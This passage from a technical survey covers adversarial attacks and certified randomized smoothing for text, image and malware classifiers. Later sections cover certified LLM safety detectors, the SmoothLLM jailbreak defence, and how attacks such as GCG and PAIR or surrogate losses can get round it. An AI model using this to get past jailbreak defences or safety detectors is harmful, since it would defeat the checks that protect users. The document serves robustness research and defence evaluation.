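Smoothing is unnecessary when the benefit of changes is submodular, the condition behind the 63 per cent guarantee mentioned earlier. Let *f*(*S*) be the benefit of changing the sites in a set *S*, meaning the largest drop in attack loss that any replacements at those sites can achieve. Submodularity then means that, for every larger set *T* containing *S* and every site *i* outside *T*,

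$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T).$$

The benefit of making several changes together then can't exceed the sum of their separate benefits, so every useful combination contains at least one change that helps by itself. The barrier in the *k*-switch example therefore can't arise.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose that the best *m* changes achieve a benefit of *f*\*. At any point in the search, adding all of them would close the remaining gap to *f*\*. By submodularity, at least one of them closes 1/*m* of the gap alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *m* steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most

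$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m f^* \;\le\; \frac{f^*}{e}.$$

This gives the guarantee of 1 − 1/*e*, or 63 per cent. With five changes, it rises to 67 per cent. No efficient method that relies only on evaluating *f* can guarantee a fixed share above 63 per cent for every submodular problem, so smoothing couldn't improve the worst case.

*Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* proves that the condition holds for a simplified convolutional network in which each filter outputs only its highest value anywhere in the text. If one change raises a filter's output from 1 to 3 and another raises it from 1 to 4, the second adds 3 by itself but only 1 after the first. The proof requires that the filters' windows don't overlap, that their output weights aren't negative, and that every permitted replacement raises the input to every filter. The other proof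 covers a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, while the recurrent classifier in the paper's experiments had 512.

Computing *f*(*S*) exactly also means trying every combination of replacements at the chosen sites, but in practice ordinary greedy attacks fix each replacement when they choose it.

The paper's experiments suggest that it helps to consider changes jointly. One attack replaced words one at a time, and another used the gradient to pick up to five words and tried combinations of replacements for them. With up to 20 per cent of the words changed, the first attack had a success rate of 28.4 per cent against a convolutional news classifier. The joint attack reached 45.4 per cent and took about a fifth of the time. A method that relied on the gradient alone reached 12.8 per cent. Interactions between words may explain part of the joint attack's lead. Another explanation given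 in the paper is dropout, which added noise to the classifier's output and hid the small gains from single replacements.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the loss and doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds. Suppose the best attack on a two-class model raises the probability of the wrong label from 0.10 to 0.60. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of that increase, which would bring the probability to about 0.42, where the model still answers correctly.

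## How certified randomized smoothing differs

A search that finds no adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists, as Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Another method might find one. The defence known as randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It then gives a proven guarantee, called a certificate, that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter that answer. The share of copies that receive the answer is an average over noise, like the attacker's averaged loss. Averaging makes both quantities smooth, which gives the attacker's search a direction and also limits how fast the share can change as the input changes.

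### The Gaussian certificate

The defence starts from any classifier *f*, called the base classifier. (In earlier sections *f* stood for an attack loss.) The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every coordinate of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\bigr], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

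Suppose that *f* gives the winning class at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that *g* then returns the same class for every input closer than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

in Euclidean distance. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

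With two classes, the proof finds the worst possible base classifier *f*, given only that *f* assigns 90 per cent of the noisy copies to class A. If the attacker shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies shift with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, class A loses the most votes if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its share is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.75 at a distance of 0.3 and 0.50 at a distance of 0.64.

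The earlier section on continuous noise gives a cruder bound. Gaussian smoothing there turned a jump from 1 to 0 into a slope of at most 0.40/σ, and no classifier's vote share can change faster than that. With σ = 0.5, the input must move at least 0.50 for the share to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The theorem gives a larger radius because the slope can reach its maximum only where the votes are evenly split.

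The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, which can be a network of any size or even a random function, but it requires the same σ at every input. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for every longer shift some base classifier with those shares would change the answer of *g*. The true radius for a particular *f* may still be much larger, so an input without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which no shift changes the prediction but the certified radius is close to zero.

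### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute a network's exact vote shares, so the defender has to estimate them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on its share with 99.9 per cent confidence. They set $p_B$ to 1 minus this bound and issue a certificate only if the bound exceeds one half.

The bound makes the radius smaller. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, the lower bound is 0.867, and the radius in the example drops from 0.64 to 0.56. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius is 0.63. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because the sample might have missed a few copies that would vote differently. For σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is about 1.2 with 1,000 copies and 1.9 with 100,000.

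Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from the ImageNet dataset. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of the images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1 per cent.

The noise also hides what is in the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because an ordinary network has never seen such inputs and may misread them. Accuracy still fell as σ rose:

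| Radius | Best σ for that radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Doubling σ would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but stronger noise usually makes them less decisive.

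### Deleting tokens at random

Certificates don't require Gaussian noise, which makes no sense for words or bytes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general formulation that allows any noise, as long as it turns similar inputs into sufficiently similar distributions.

Suppose the defender deletes each token of a text independently with probability 0.9, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times. An attacker replaces *r* tokens. We can compare the original and changed texts by applying the same random deletions to both. With probability $0.9^r$, the deletions remove all *r* changed positions, so the remaining tokens are identical and the base classifier gives the same answer. The answers can differ only in the other cases, so no class probability can shift by more than $1 - 0.9^r$.

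| Replaced tokens | Largest possible shift | Vote share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | above 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.190 | above 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.271 | above 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.344 | above 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.410 | above 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.469 | above 0.969 |
| 7 | 0.522 | none is enough |

A class with more than 77.1 per cent of the votes keeps its majority after any three tokens are replaced. With seven replacements, the vote share could shift by more than one half, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. A higher deletion rate allows more replacements to be certified. At 99 per cent, the maximum is 68, but a text of 100 tokens then keeps only one token on average.

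In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) prove the same bound for edit distance, where the *r* changes can be any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Inserting a token, unlike replacing one, shifts everything after it, so their proof lines up the two texts by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that both contain in the same order.

The certificate is stronger when the attacker is limited to one kind of edit. Suppose the winner has 95 per cent of the votes at a deletion rate of 0.9. The general bound covers five edits. If the attacker can only insert tokens, the noise deletes all *r* inserted tokens with probability $0.9^r$ and still deletes the original tokens at the same rate, so the winner keeps at least $0.95 \times 0.9^r$ of the votes, which is a majority for up to six insertions.

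If the attacker can only remove tokens, the limit is 21 tokens. The defender's noise removes the same *r* tokens with probability $0.9^r$, and the draws in which it does so have the same distribution as noisy copies of the shortened text. The base classifier errs on 5 per cent of all draws from the original, so it errs on at most $0.05/0.9^r$ of the draws from the shortened text. This bound stays below one half up to *r* = 21.

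### Replacing values at random

Lee and colleagues use noise that keeps each coordinate with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. For on-off choices, this is flip noise. The attacker may change up to *r* coordinates to any values.

The comparison used for deletion is too weak here. Suppose the flip probability is 10 per cent and the attacker changes one switch. That switch has its original setting in 90 per cent of the noisy copies of the original input but in only 10 per cent of the noisy copies of the changed input. The two distributions overlap by 20 per cent, so the comparison would allow a shift of 0.8.

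Lee and colleagues get a better bound by constructing the worst base classifier greedily, assigning correct votes first where they will lose the most value. If the winner has 95 per cent of the votes, 90 points go to copies with the original setting, and these shrink to 10 points after the attack. The remaining 5 points must come from copies with the flipped setting, which become nine times as common, so they grow to 45. The total is 55 per cent, still a majority. In this example, the winner needs more than 94.4 per cent of the votes to survive one change and more than 99.4 per cent to survive two.

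On ImageNet, where each coordinate is one colour value of one pixel, this method certified 53.8 per cent of test images against a change to one coordinate and 17.6 per cent against changes to seven. Smoothing with Gaussian noise certified 37.2 and 13.8 per cent.

Lee and colleagues could check every possible one- or two-pixel attack on black-and-white images of digits. The smoothed classifier was correct and robust to any one-pixel change on 95.4 per cent of the images, and the certificates covered 92.1 per cent. For two pixels, the true figure was 92.6 per cent, but the certificates covered only 77.4 per cent. A certificate must hold for every possible base classifier, so it can greatly understate the robustness of a particular one.

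### Certified malware and text classifiers

RS-Del's main test was malware detection. The base model, MalConv, reads a program as a sequence of bytes, and the attacker may insert, delete or substitute bytes anywhere. On one of two datasets, the smoothed detector reached a certified accuracy of 91 per cent at a distance of 128 bytes. The next table gives results on that dataset at different deletion rates. Its last column is the highest radius possible with a unanimous vote under the formula above.

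| Deletion rate | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified radius, in bytes | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is at or just below the limit in every row, so for a typical file the deletion rate restricts the certificate, and the detector's votes are nearly unanimous. Programs evidently contain so much redundancy that the detector can classify them from one byte in 200. Deletion reduced accuracy more on the second dataset, where a rate of 99 per cent lowered it from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent.

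These radii are small compared with whole files, since 137 bytes is about 0.06 per cent of a typical program in the test. They can still matter, because 83 per cent of matches from a widely used set of detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried changed files by far more than the certified distance.

A defender can also lower the share of votes needed to flag a file. If 5 per cent is enough, a unanimous vote at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent gives a radius of 597 bytes instead of 138. By adjusting the thresholds, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. This weakens the certificates for harmless files, but attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious.

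A single deletion rate suits ordinary text poorly because lengths vary widely. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts. A film review of 460 words, twice the average length in their data, loses 95 per cent of its words instead of 90 per cent. This requires a new proof because adding a word lengthens the text and so changes the deletion rate for every other word. The proof can then no longer apply the same random deletions to the original and altered texts. The new proof bounds the votes separately for each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

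A second version, AdaptDel+, uses training data to choose how many words to keep at each length. The table gives accuracy without an attack and, in brackets, the mean certified radius in words. Wrong predictions count as a radius of zero.

| Task | No smoothing | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five-class reviews | 69.3% | 58.6% (0.75) | 57.0% (0.99) | 56.2% (0.77) |
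| IMDB, film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% (2.35) | 88.0% (2.86) | 88.1% (2.77) |
| SpamAssassin, spam | 98.0% | 97.8% (5.03) | 97.7% (6.25) | 96.9% (12.35) |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% (4.94) | 97.9% (5.65) | 95.1% (10.69) |

(The paper's table misprints two dataset names, but a later appendix table has them right.) The fixed rate can't certify more than six edits, so its average of 5.03 on spam is close to the limit. The adaptive methods exceed that limit on long texts.

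The paper reports an average gain of over 50 per cent in mean radius for both methods. In the figures above, the gain over the fixed rate is 71 per cent for AdaptDel+ but only 23 per cent for AdaptDel. The paper also reports that a certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. Each extra certified edit multiplies the number of texts covered by a very large factor, so a few more edits are enough to produce this increase.

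A large certified radius would be undesirable on some tasks. Changing one word turns "He likes cats" into "He hates cats", so a sentiment classifier certified to give the same label after that change must get one of the two sentences wrong.

### Certified safety detectors

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) certifies a safety detector, a language model that judges whether a prompt is harmful. The method randomly masks or replaces parts of the prompt and averages the detector's verdicts into a score. A certificate guarantees that a harmful prompt's score stays above a threshold the user chooses.

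For masking, Chen and colleagues derive the same formula as for deletion and prove that it can't be improved without further information about the detector. If the noise masks each token with probability β, changing *d* tokens lowers the score by at most $1 - \beta^d$. They used β = 0.1, so a single changed token could lower the score by 0.9, and a majority vote would certify nothing. Certificates are possible only because the threshold is far below one half. With two changed tokens, even a perfect initial score guarantees no more than 0.01 after the attack, so one alarm in 100 noisy copies must be enough to reject a prompt. The base detector must therefore raise almost no false alarms, and they report none on ordinary requests from several datasets.

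With random replacement at the same rate, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o and 1.54 for one built on Llama-3-8B. Changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, so the radius has an upper limit, which Chen and colleagues estimate at 2.12 tokens from human judgement. The GPT-4o detector is close to this limit, but they warn that results are worse for longer requests.

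Against a weaker attacker, who can only add tokens to the end of the prompt, the average certificate covered 6.41 added tokens at a noise rate of 25 per cent. (The abstract attributes this figure to GPT-4o, but the results list it under Llama-3-8B.) In practice, attacks often add about 20 tokens. With 25 per cent noise, the masking formula guarantees a score of at most 1 in 4,096 after six added tokens, so the detector again depends on an extremely low threshold.

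*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies detectors that judge a text and an image together. It uses a threshold τ well below one half, which changes the Gaussian radius to $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.46.

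Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates for the text and the image don't add up to a joint one. Suppose a majority-vote detector flags 80 per cent of the noisy copies, with a deletion rate of 0.9 for the text and σ = 0.5 for the image. The detection is certified against three replaced tokens if only the text changes, or within a radius of 0.42 if only the image changes. But three replaced tokens could reduce the share of copies flagged to 52.9 per cent, which leaves a radius of only 0.04 for the image. Delattre and colleagues avoid this problem by finding the worst base classifier for both changes at once.

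### The two uses of smoothing side by side

| | Smoothing an attack loss | Certified smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the noise | The attacker, who can change it at any step | The defender, before the attack |
| What is averaged | Attack losses | Votes for each class |
| Whether the noise may shrink | Yes, often to zero | No, the certificate holds for one fixed noise rule |
| What sampling error does | It sends the search in a poor direction | It can produce a false certificate |
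| What the result concerns | One input to the original model | Every input within the radius, given to the smoothed classifier |

The averaged loss and the majority vote can disagree. Suppose the margin loss is 0 on the 60 per cent of noisy copies where the model errs, and 5 on the rest. The averaged loss is 2, which suggests that the model is safe, although the wrong class wins the vote. Certificates also require an average of bounded values, such as votes that count as 0 or 1. In the deletion example with three replaced tokens, the two texts can lead to different answers in 27.1 per cent of draws. The vote share can therefore shift by at most 0.271, but a loss with no upper limit could change by any amount in those draws.

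An attacker can shrink the noise freely because all that matters is whether the final input fools the original model. A defender who reduces the noise level σ gets a different smoothed classifier and has to count its votes again. The defender also can't simply choose a convenient σ for each input, because the attacked input might then receive different noise from the original input. AdaptDel allows the noise to vary between inputs only because its proof accounts for this difference.

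Sampling error also matters less to the attacker, because one evaluation of the true loss after a noisy search shows whether the attack worked. The defender can't check a certificate this way. According to Huang and colleagues, a 128-byte certificate for a 10-kilobyte file covers more than $10^{606}$ files, far too many to test. The defender relies on a confidence bound instead, and at 99.9 per cent confidence there is still up to a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate is false.

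### Why a smoother attack loss certifies nothing

An averaged loss is smooth because of the noise. The slope of a vote share is at most 0.40/σ for every base classifier, including one that an attacker can fool with a tiny change. So a smooth loss surface is not evidence that the base classifier is robust.

A high averaged loss isn't evidence of robustness either, because individual inputs can succeed even when the average is high. This happened in the five-switch example, where strong flip noise obscured the joint attack.

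A certificate for the smoothed classifier doesn't protect its base model, because averaging over noise can hide a narrow region where the base model is wrong. Suppose the base classifier takes a single number and is correct everywhere except in a band of width 0.002, centred 0.1 away from the input. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, only about 0.16 per cent of the noisy copies land in the band. The smoothed classifier therefore has a certified radius of about 1.5, even though shifting the input by 0.1 makes the base model misclassify it.

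Text classifiers can behave the same way. A base model might err whenever a certain token appears and be correct on every other text, so inserting the token once always fools it. With a deletion rate of 0.9, the token is deleted in 90 per cent of the smoothed classifier's draws, so the majority vote is still correct. Even with six copies of the token, 53 per cent of the votes are correct, as the certificate guarantees, but a seventh lowers the share to 48 per cent. If a defender certifies the smoothed classifier but runs the base model once per query to save time, a single copy is enough to cause an error.

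## Attacking a classifier that is itself smoothed

An input that fools the base model may well fail against the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. For a fair test, an evaluator therefore has to include the defender's noise when optimising the attack.

### The loss of an average and the average of losses

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed an attack on classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise. Let $F_y(x)$ be the probability that the base network assigns to the correct class *y*. The attack averages this probability over the noise δ, then looks for a nearby input *x′* at which the cross-entropy of the average is as high as possible:

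$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le r}\; -\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[F_y(x'+\delta)\bigr].$$

(Earlier sections gave the attack loss the opposite sign, so the attacker minimised it there.) A similar-looking objective takes the logarithm before averaging, which gives $\mathbb{E}[-\log F_y(x'+\delta)]$. Cohen and colleagues had suggested this version and found it ineffective.

The loss of the average probability can differ widely from the average of the individual losses. Suppose the classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy of the input and 0.001 on another. The average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80. The individual losses are 0.11 and 6.91, which average 3.51.

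By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The negative logarithm is convex, so the average loss is an upper bound on the loss that the attacker wants to raise. Raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise what lies below it. With two classes and four noisy copies, the average loss can prefer the wrong input:

| Probability of the correct class in each copy | Loss of the average | Average loss | Correct votes |
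|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.39 | 1.81 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 of 4 |

The second input fools the smoothed classifier and the first doesn't, but the first has the higher average loss.

The gradients differ in the same way. A copy's margin is its raw score for the correct class minus its raw score for the other class. With the two copies at 0.9 and 0.001, the gradient of the average loss puts ten times as much weight on lowering the margin of the copy at 0.001, even though that copy already votes for the wrong class. The gradient of the loss of the average puts ninety times as much weight on the copy at 0.9, whose vote the attack still has to change. The average loss's fault is similar to that of cross-entropy in the graph attacks described earlier.

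The logarithm causes all of this. Salman and colleagues point out that the attacker can leave it out and minimise the average probability directly, since the same input minimises both.

The average probability only approximates the vote. If three copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.43, which looks like a successful attack, but two of the three still vote for the correct class. The evaluator therefore has to check the final input against the actual vote. A steeper softmax would bring the probabilities closer to votes of 0 or 1. Salman and colleagues expect this to improve the best solution but make it harder to find, much like lowering the temperature in Gumbel-softmax.

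### How many noisy copies an attack needs

At each step, the attack averages the probabilities for *m* noisy copies, takes the logarithm of the average and differentiates the result. With *m* = 1, no averaging happens before the logarithm, so the expected gradient is that of the average loss, the misleading objective. The estimate approaches the right gradient as *m* grows.

Experiments by Salman and colleagues fit this. They attacked the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With one noisy copy per step, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack that ignored the smoothing and targeted the base network, but it grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128. They also tried estimating the gradient from loss values alone, which can be done even with the hard votes. That attack was quite weak, and they suspect its estimates were too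 noisy.

They then used the attack for adversarial training. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43 to 58 per cent at a radius of 0.5, and from 22 to 38 per cent at a radius of 1.0. Adversarial training against the base network gave noticeably smaller certificates. The certificates don't depend on any attack, so a weak test can't explain the gain. The new classifiers' certified accuracy was even higher than the older ones' accuracy under attack.

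### Attacks on the deletion-smoothed malware detector

RS-Del, the malware detector that deletes bytes at random, poses two further problems for gradient attacks. The first is that these attacks require a network that looks up embeddings first and computes everything else from them, but RS-Del deletes bytes before the lookup. Huang and colleagues looked up embeddings for all the bytes and then deleted the embeddings of the selected bytes, which gives the same result. The second problem is that a count of votes has no useful gradient, so they followed Salman and colleagues and averaged the base model's probabilities instead.

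The table compares direct attacks, which were optimised against RS-Del, with transferred attacks, which were optimised against an ordinary detector and then tried on RS-Del. It gives success rates in per cent on two datasets. An attack on a file counted as a success if any of five runs worked. Disp and Slack use gradients to guide the attack, while GAMMA uses an evolutionary search.

| Attack and dataset | Ordinary detector | RS-Del, direct | RS-Del, transferred |
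|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, Sleipnir2 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Disp, VTFeed | 94.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Slack, Sleipnir2 | 57.9 | 85.3 | 2.9 |
| Slack, VTFeed | 96.0 | 43.9 | 1.0 |
| GAMMA, Sleipnir2 | 99.2 | 54.1 | 99.6 |
| GAMMA, VTFeed | 76.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The direct attacks succeeded against RS-Del on 44 to 85 per cent of files. An evaluator who had tried only transferred versions of Disp and Slack would have judged it almost immune to those two attacks. Smoothing lowered the success rate in four of the six comparisons, but Slack on one dataset and GAMMA on the other succeeded more often against RS-Del than against the ordinary detector. Huang and colleagues suggest that Slack and GAMMA change a file so drastically that they obscure the signs of malware.

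GAMMA on Sleipnir2 shows the opposite error. Files made for the ordinary detector fooled RS-Del 99.6 per cent of the time, but the direct search succeeded on only 54.1 per cent of files. It missed many files that work, possibly because it used only 100 noisy copies per prediction to save computation. Comparing 54.1 per cent with 99.2 would therefore greatly overstate the improvement from RS-Del.

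None of these successes contradicts a certificate. At the 97 per cent deletion rate used in these tests, a certificate covers changes of at most 22 bytes, whereas the median change was 17 kilobytes for Disp, 35 kilobytes for Slack and 2 megabytes for GAMMA. Two other attacks changed only a few dozen bytes and never fooled RS-Del, but this is weak evidence for smoothing because they fooled the ordinary detector on at most 1 per cent of files.

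### The differentiability argument for SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used smoothing to defend language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it should refuse. The defence changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, checks whether the model's response to each copy is harmful, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. It reduced the success rate of the greedy search GCG from 98 per cent on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2 to below 1 per cent on both.

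The paper also contains a proposition that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and that GCG therefore can't attack it adaptively, meaning with the defence taken into account. The proof relies on the random sampling and the majority vote. This is reasonable as a claim about one algorithm, because GCG needs a gradient and the defended system as a whole doesn't provide one.

The defence may not be robust even though it isn't differentiable. The undefended problem isn't differentiable either, because a judge's verdict on a response is 0 or 1. As Robey and colleagues explain, GCG gets around this with a surrogate, a differentiable loss that stands in for the verdict. An attacker can look for a surrogate for the defended system too, or estimate from loss values how the average verdict changes. RS-Del's votes had no useful gradient, but soft averages were enough to attack it. Some attacks don't need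 gradients. PAIR, which rewrites a request in ordinary language, succeeded on 82 per cent of requests to Vicuna without the defence and 47 per cent with it.

Robey and colleagues also built a differentiable surrogate, ran GCG on it, and found the resulting attacks no stronger against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. This is better evidence than the proposition, but the surrogate differs from the defence. It perturbs tokens instead of characters, and only in the part of the prompt that the attack controls, whereas SmoothLLM perturbs the whole prompt. It also averages the individual losses.

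Here the attacker wants a low loss, so the average loss misleads in a different way. Suppose the wanted response has a probability of 0.9 in three noisy copies of one input and one in a billion in the fourth. The average loss is 5.26. For a second input, where the probability is 0.1 in all four copies, the average loss is only 2.30, although the first input is far more likely to win the vote. One copy with a very low probability can therefore steer the search away from the better input. If the attack fails, the defence could be robust, or the average loss could be a poor surrogate for the vote.

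### The ideal classifier and the one that runs

A certificate applies to an ideal classifier that averages over all possible noise. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) stress in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that the deployed classifier, which uses a limited number of noisy copies of the input, can give different answers to the same input near a decision boundary.

Suppose the correct class would get 60 per cent of the votes over all possible noise, with σ = 0.5. The ideal classifier's answer is then certified within a radius of 0.13. A deployed version that takes a plain majority over 100 noisy copies gets the unchanged input wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. Someone who submits that input 100 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

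Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a randomly smoothed classifier fell as an attacker resubmitted the same images, even with 100 copies per prediction. Their simulation always returned the most common class. Cohen and colleagues use a rule that abstains when the vote is close. In the example above, that rule would almost never return the wrong class, but would abstain about nine times in ten.

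Lucas and colleagues propose reusing the same noise for every prediction, so that repeated queries with the same input return the same answer. Under a white-box gradient attack, the fixed and random versions were about equally accurate when they used five or more copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from averaging rather than unpredictability. However, the confidence bound behind a certificate assumes that the noise is independent of the input, and an attacker who knows the fixed noise can violate that assumption by choosing an input based on it.

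Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Maho and colleagues ran three label-only attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers and found that the attacks were less effective with fewer copies, although certificates need many copies. The attacks use a binary search to locate the decision boundary, and inconsistent answers near the boundary disrupt the search. This hinders these particular attacks but doesn't mean that fewer adversarial inputs exist.

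### What a failed attack shows

If a certificate covers the changed input, a failed attack tests the code but adds nothing to the proof. A repeatable success would point to a bug or to one of the rare false certificates. Beyond the certified radius, a failure means only that this search found nothing. Maho and colleagues' attacks needed changes at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Such a gap could come from conservative certificates, weak attacks or both. Over a whole test set, the ideal classifier's true accuracy under the worst permitted attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best attack tried, apart from sampling error.

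Without a certificate, there is no proven lower limit on the classifier's robustness, so any estimate of it depends on the quality of the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first attacking a randomised defence with its randomness fixed. If this attack fails, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate starts to fall.

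SmoothLLM falls between the two cases because its guarantee depends on an assumption about the attacks. Robey and colleagues assume that a jailbreak always fails once at least *k* characters of its adversarial part have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this and found that success rates fall as more characters change but don't reach zero. For one combination of attack and model, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3 per cent.

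They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that a jailbreak with at least *k* changed characters still works with probability at most ε. In their example, *k* is 6 and ε is 5 per cent. But they estimate ε from existing attacks and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the noise, partly because character changes aren't differentiable. The guarantee therefore provides little assurance against an attack designed to survive the changes.

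The measured rate is an average over many jailbreaks, so it doesn't establish that the assumption holds for each one. If one jailbreak in twenty survived every perturbation and the others survived none, the average would be 5 per cent, but the defence would fail against that one every time.
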